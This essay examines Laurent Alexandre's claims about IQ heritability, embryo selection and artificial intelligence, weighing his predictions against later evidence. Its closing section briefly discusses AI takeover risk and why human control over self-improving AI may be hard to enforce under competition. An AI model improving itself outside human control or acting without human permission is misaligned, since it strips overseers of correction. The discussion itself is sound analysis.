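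Heritability has one direct use, predicting the results of selective breeding, so it can be used to check the headline about gifted women. Suppose the brightest 2% of women, who would average about 36 IQ points above the mean, each had one more child with a man of average IQ. The parents would average 18 points above the mean, and at a heritability of 0.5 their children would average 9 points above it. These children would make up about 1% of births. Even if the genetic assumptions are right, the national average would therefore rise by only roughly a tenth of a point in a generation, or twice that if the fathers were equally bright.

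### How researchers estimate it

Most of Alexandre's figures come from twin studies. Identical twins share all their DNA, and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people, so researchers estimate how much of the variation in intelligence scores is genetic by doubling the difference between the two kinds of twins' correlations. If the scores of identical twins correlate at 0.80 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55, the estimate is twice 0.25, or 0.5. This assumes that parents treat fraternal twins as similarly as identical twins, which Perdry disputes. If more similar treatment accounted for 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation, the estimate would drop to 0.4.

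In a newer method, researchers search the genomes of many people for variants that are slightly more common in those with, say, more years of education, then add up the variants into a polygenic score for each person. Such a score can predict an outcome without explaining it. Foucart gives the example of a society that bars blue-eyed children from school, where the method would link the genetic markers for blue eyes to illiteracy. Reich's article describes a real case, in which Daniel Benjamin's team found 74 variants associated with more education in data on over 400,000 people. A later study in Iceland showed that the same variants also tend to make people have children later. Some of them may keep people in education for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

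### Which of his claims hold up

Alexandre is right that genes, and not only environment, contribute to differences in test scores and schooling, and the evidence for this has grown since 2018. By 2022 geneticists had data on three million people and could use a polygenic score to account for 12 to 16% of the variation in years of education. In November 2025 a team writing in *Nature* compared the whole genomes of nearly 350,000 British volunteers. Across 34 traits, the variants they measured accounted on average for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same data. That makes it harder to dismiss heritability as an artefact of family studies, although most of the traits were physical.

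His figure of "more than 50%" is within the range that twin studies give for adult IQ, but it is a high estimate and not settled. His attack on Bourdieu is much weaker. In the 2022 data, the association between the score and years of education shrank by about half once researchers took the parents' DNA into account, so much of what looked like the effect of the child's genes came from other sources, including the home that the parents provide. In January 2018, just before the dispute, Augustine Kong's team reported that genetic variants parents carry but do not pass on still predict how far their children go in school. Because the children do not have these variants, some of the advantage must come through upbringing or social circumstances, much as Bourdieu thought.

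Alexandre also told Bloëdt that no technology can raise people's cognitive abilities. But a 2018 meta-analysis covering some 600,000 people found that an extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points.

The researchers' statement has held up when read literally, because a "strictly biological" chain from a common variant to a difference in thinking is a very demanding standard. But it could leave readers thinking that genes hardly matter, and the sibling studies are evidence against that. Chance determines which of their parents' variants each sibling inherits, and siblings with higher genetic scores tend to stay in school longer.

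### Choosing embryos

Alexandre expects parents to act on such scores. In an interview summarised in Gènéthique's *Interview Laurent Alexandre when convenience eugenics is within our grasp*, he said that we had "entered the eugenics century". He predicted that prenatal tests would first end births of children with intellectual disabilities. Screening would then end births of children with diseases that kill before the age of 15, such as severe muscular disorders, and parents would later choose gifted embryos. By 2023 he was presenting that choice as social justice. In Revue Politique, he wrote that the new school would begin before birth and asked whether French intellectual elites had the moral right to forbid families of modest means to raise their babies' IQ.

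This was a good forecast of what companies would sell. Foucart reports that American fertility clinics have offered wealthy clients embryo selection by polygenic score since the late 2010s, and in 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began selling IQ predictions.

The likely gains are modest. Suppose a score accounted for 10% of the variation in IQ, and a couple picked the highest-scoring of five embryos. Because embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do, their predicted IQs would typically lie within three or four points of the couple's average, and the best of the five would be about four points above it. The gain would be smaller if part of the score's predictive power came from family background, as it does with scores for education.

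In the same essay, Alexandre dismisses the French government's halving of first-year primary class sizes in its poorest districts. By his own figures, the policy raised results by 0.08 standard deviations in French and 0.13 in mathematics, and cut the share of pupils in serious difficulty with mathematics from 40% to 34%. The mathematics gain would be about two points on an IQ scale. The embryo calculation gives twice that on generous assumptions, but selecting embryos requires IVF.

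## What he has said about artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2026

AI became Alexandre's main subject in 2016 and 2017, and he applied his views on IQ to it. He gave evidence twice to a parliamentary inquiry on AI, then published *La guerre des intelligences* ("The war of intelligences", 2017), a book about how AI would change education. In it, he treats AI mainly as a danger to people with low IQs.

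### The argument of "La guerre des intelligences"

Alexandre expects AI to become almost free while human intelligence stays expensive. When something becomes free, he told the inquiry, its substitutes lose their market and the things people use alongside it gain value. Free transcription software, for example, takes work from typists but saves time for the journalists who used to pay them. Alexandre thinks unskilled workers are in the typist's position and skilled workers in the journalist's. He told Miailhe (2018), in *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique*, that the least gifted and least innovative people therefore risk being left behind.

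Education is his first remedy, but he told Miailhe that it would not be enough, and that democracy would not survive if the present gaps in IQ lasted. Picard's review, *La Guerre des Intelligences* (2018), quotes a blunter claim from the book, that school is an obsolete technology because "everything happens before birth". He therefore expects people to use technology to raise intelligence. A minority, the "Amish of intelligence", would refuse, and humanity would split in two, with the state having to support those who had fallen behind.

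AI is cheap for everyday questions, but heavy use of the best systems is expensive. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If heavy use stays expensive, people who can pay for it will have an advantage that has little to do with their IQ.

Alexandre also contradicted himself about whose jobs AI would replace. He told the inquiry that the work AI would replace was unskilled, but later in the same speech he said that robots replace unskilled jobs, while AI without a robot can replace highly skilled ones. He expected robots to remain expensive and slow to develop. By that reasoning, a radiologist's job is more at risk than a cleaner's, and the least gifted may not suffer most.

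His claim about schools conflicts with evidence in his own book. According to Picard, Alexandre writes that average French IQ fell by 4 points between 1990 and 2009, and that installing latrines raises IQ as surely as schooling does, because it protects children's brains from infection. Genes do not change that much in 19 years, so if the fall was real, it was caused mostly by people's surroundings, which governments can change.

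Enhancement is also too slow to solve the problem he describes. A child born from an embryo selected when the book came out would be about nine in 2027, when Alexandre now expects AI to surpass nearly all humans.

He is more persuasive when he argues against the idea that machines will handle data while humans specialise in care. That idea rests on the economist David Ricardo's 1817 law of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries both gain if each concentrates on what it does relatively best, even if one of them is better at everything. Alexandre grants that this makes economic sense, but he objects that people who only comfort sick children will have no say over the systems that run everything else. He compares them to a country that specialises in firecrackers in the age of the atomic bomb. Ricardo's law does not address this objection, because it describes gains from trade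 and assumes that each side stays in control of its own affairs.

### Before parliament

On 19 January 2017, Alexandre spoke for about twenty minutes at a public hearing in the Senate. He said that work would not disappear and that people would invent new occupations, according to the transcript in de Ganay and Gillot's *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017). A video of the speech, filmed in a single fixed shot, drew a million views on Facebook in a week, according to L'Obs' *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017). L'Obs described the speech more dramatically than the transcript supports, writing that he was signing the death certificate of hundreds of thousands of jobs.

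He wanted European companies on the scale of Google, and he wanted schools and vocational training reformed so that workers at every level could do things that AI could not. He called a universal basic income "absolutely suicidal". He said that paying people to sit out the change would lead to the world of *Metropolis* in 50 years and *The Matrix* in a century.

Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée, who chaired an official advisory council on employment, had just presented the same hearing with a study which found that automation threatened fewer than 10% of jobs but would transform about half. Alexandre said the council had underestimated AI. She replied that she was struck by "so many certainties" and that the speed of change also depends on costs and on social and ethical choices. She pointed out that supermarkets had been able to automate their tills for years and still had not finished. She added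 that it is easier to raise money by promising a breakthrough within two years than by admitting uncertainty. Alexandre answered that he had called the future unpredictable and had no certainties. He had called it unpredictable, but he had also just told the hearing that microeconomics made his conclusion about unskilled work inescapable.

His standing as an expert was also doubtful on technical matters. Dominique Gillot, who co-wrote the inquiry's report, introduced him as a "neurologist surgeon", although he is a urologist. In earlier evidence, in November 2016, he had said that nobody can trace an algorithm's workings because it changes continually as it processes data. But companies usually train a model and then freeze it until the next release. Models are hard to trace because researchers cannot yet explain most of what the billions of numbers inside them do.

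He also seems to have overstated again how much data sequencing a genome produces. He told the Senate that sequencing one patient produces 20 terabytes. That is about 200 times the usual amount, though he may have been counting image files that laboratories throw away.

Reviewers of the book had milder reservations. Picard, an emeritus professor of neuroradiology, thought some of its predictions were probably exaggerated but worth thinking about. Agence Europe's review, *La guerre des intelligences*, recommended the book but warned that the author's personal beliefs run through it.

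Alexandre answered in L'Obs that he was a populariser at most. That is a fair description, and a populariser does not need to have built an AI system. But parliament was hearing him as a witness on national policy, and L'Obs counted him among the speakers who could charge €5,000 to €12,000 a lecture.

### How his early predictions turned out

Alexandre made the following predictions to the inquiry, to Miailhe and in the book.

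| Prediction | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mediocre human coding will not hold out against AI beyond 2025 | Right about ability |
| AI will advance much faster than robots, and versatile robots will not be common before 2030 | Right so far |
| American and Chinese companies will dominate AI | Right |
| AI will beat the best radiologists before 2030 | Open |
| Orthodontists will disappear by 2030 | Open, but very unlikely |
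| Building powerful AI takes a huge consumer platform to supply the data | Wrong |
| AI will have no common sense until it is conscious of itself | Probably wrong |
| Brain implants will be what speeds AI up over the next 20 years | Wrong so far |
| By 2050, everyone who is not "complementary" to AI will be unemployed or in a subsidised job | Impossible to score |

His most accurate prediction was about programming. In 2016 he expected AI to code better and faster than average programmers within fifteen years. In November 2026, about five years before that deadline, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding. The prediction holds better for coding skill than for jobs, since companies still employ programmers.

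He was also right to separate AI from robots. Carrère-Gée's council had listed cleaners, labourers, gardeners and cashiers among the most exposed workers, but the AI systems of the 2020s took on writing, translation and programming first.

The deadline for Alexandre's prediction about radiologists is three years away. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers than those who did not, with 44% fewer scan readings. This fits Alexandre's hope that workers and AI would complement each other, but it does not show that AI alone beats the best radiologists.

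His mistake about data had the largest consequences for policy. He argued that France had the programmers but lacked the data, which only companies with billions of users could collect, and that Europe should therefore loosen its privacy rules. Google fits this theory, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no search engine or social network when they built their first strong models, and both relied heavily on text from the public web. They also needed enormous computing power and investors willing to pay for it, which weaker privacy rules would not have given Europe.

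Today's models handle most everyday common-sense reasoning, and nobody has shown that they are conscious. Only a small number of patients have received brain implants, and AI's progress since 2017 has not depended on them. The prediction for 2050 cannot be proved wrong, because anyone who still has an ordinary job will count as complementary to AI.

### From ChatGPT to the presidential election

In 2019, Alexandre published his next AI book, *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?* ("Will AI kill democracy too?"), co-written with Jean-François Copé, a former budget minister. European Scientist's *A conversation with Laurent Alexandre* presented it as his latest book. Its subject follows from his warning to Miailhe that democracy could not survive large gaps in intelligence.

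After the release of ChatGPT, he reworked his 2017 book as *La guerre des intelligences* (2023), with a new subtitle and 134 more pages. Librarians had classed the original under teaching methods but put the new version under artificial intelligence. In 2024 he returned to his older theme of immortality with *ChatGPT va nous rendre immortels* ("ChatGPT will make us immortal").

In his 2023 essay for Revue Politique, he gave GPT-4 a verbal IQ of 155 and wrote that ChatGPT's IQ was rising by 3 points a month. At that pace it would have passed 195 by the middle of 2024. Only about one person in eight billion would score that high, and higher scores mean very little because IQ ranks people against one another. On his figures, AI should therefore have overtaken every living human by then, but he now gives 2027 as the date.

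In 2025 he published *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying"), a book on education written with Olivier Babeau of the Institut Sapiens. In 21News' *Face à l'IA, l'université envoie nos enfants au casse-pipe*, he says that universities are sending young people to the slaughter by preparing them for jobs that AI is changing beyond recognition. He recommends that they teach themselves, take very short courses and become fluent in several AI systems. This advice suits able and motivated students, who by his own account were likely to manage anyway, but offers much less to the people he has worried about since 2017.

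He has since become more hopeful about schools. In *L'IA peut-elle sauver l'école, les profs et les élèves*, published in Atlantico on 10 November 2026 during protests by secondary-school pupils, he calls AI the best teacher in the world, provided that schools demand more of their pupils. This condition is sensible. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower in an exam taken without it than pupils who had never used one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

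### The interview of November 2026

Alexandre's newest book, *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the last-chance presidential election"), is about the 2027 French election. Jérôme Colombain, a technology journalist, interviewed him about it. In *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA*, Colombain (2026) calls Alexandre the book's co-author but doesn't name the other writer.

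Colombain's notice quotes Alexandre as saying that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humans in 2027. In the interview, he says nearly all humans, which is a much safer claim. He cites mathematics, where researchers who once said AI would never solve high-level problems now find that it can outdo them. This is a good example, since AI systems have settled several famous open problems in 2026.

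METR's figures also partly support the date. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the pace holds, they will reach about 350 hours by the end of 2027, or a little over two months of full-time work. But most of METR's tasks involve software, and a model that fails half the time is not yet reliable. Alexandre's date is plausible for work that someone can check, but much more doubtful for other work.

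In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those two kinds of work. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Carrère-Gée had said much the same about supermarket tills. If they are right, AI could outscore most people on most tests in 2027, and French schools and ministries could still stay much as they are now for years afterwards.

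Alexandre expects superintelligence to arrive during the next president's term, so he wants to replace ministers, senior officials, prefects, ambassadors and heads of regional education authorities who do not understand AI. He told Colombain that some politicians know AI well, but that many never use it and repeat their advisers' notes. He said others understand the issue but avoid it because it frightens voters and has no simple answer.

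This is more practical than it sounds because, although most French civil servants have strong job protection, the government can already appoint and dismiss prefects, ambassadors and heads of education authorities at its discretion. It would be harder to decide who should judge whether an official understands AI. Kapoor and colleagues also call for institutional reform, but changing how a ministry works takes longer than replacing the person who runs it.

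Alexandre also said that AI's great weakness, its rate of hallucination, is disappearing. This is true of only some models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know, when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. It reported rates of 4% and 11% for two Google models and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). If two models each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, one with a 4% rate would give about two wrong answers to the other 40, and one with a 59% rate would give about 24.

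### What he would forbid AI to do

In 2017 Alexandre told the Senate that training and Europe's dependence on foreign technology were more urgent concerns than fantasies about machines with minds of their own. He cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that nothing like *The Terminator* was possible before 2035. Soon afterwards he told Miailhe that AI was unlikely to stay aligned with human interests forever, but he would not say whether hostile systems might appear in 20, 200 or 2,000 years.

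By 2026, people inside the leading companies were predicting much earlier dates. On 8 September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Developpez.com's *Nous sommes vraiment convaincus que l'IA pourrait exterminer toute l'humanité* (2026). Two days later, Alexandre and four other contributors discussed that figure in Atlantico's *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026).

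He told Colombain in November that, from a purely rational point of view, AI might govern better than politicians, but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous. He described it as an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity. He would not allow it to improve itself without control or make decisions without human permission.

The two limits are reasonable, but his earlier arguments imply that they would be hard to enforce. He told Miailhe that competition between companies and between states ruled out any halt to AI research, and that countries would use AI to get ahead whatever the risks. A laboratory that lets its AI improve itself freely would gain on one that waits for human approval, so the same competition works against his first limit. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and he has not said how much human supervision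 would count as control.

His second limit requires people who can judge an AI's decision before they approve it. But in 2016 he told parliament that requiring traceable algorithms would always hold back a European AI industry. An official who cannot find out how a system reached its recommendation can still approve it, but mostly on trust.
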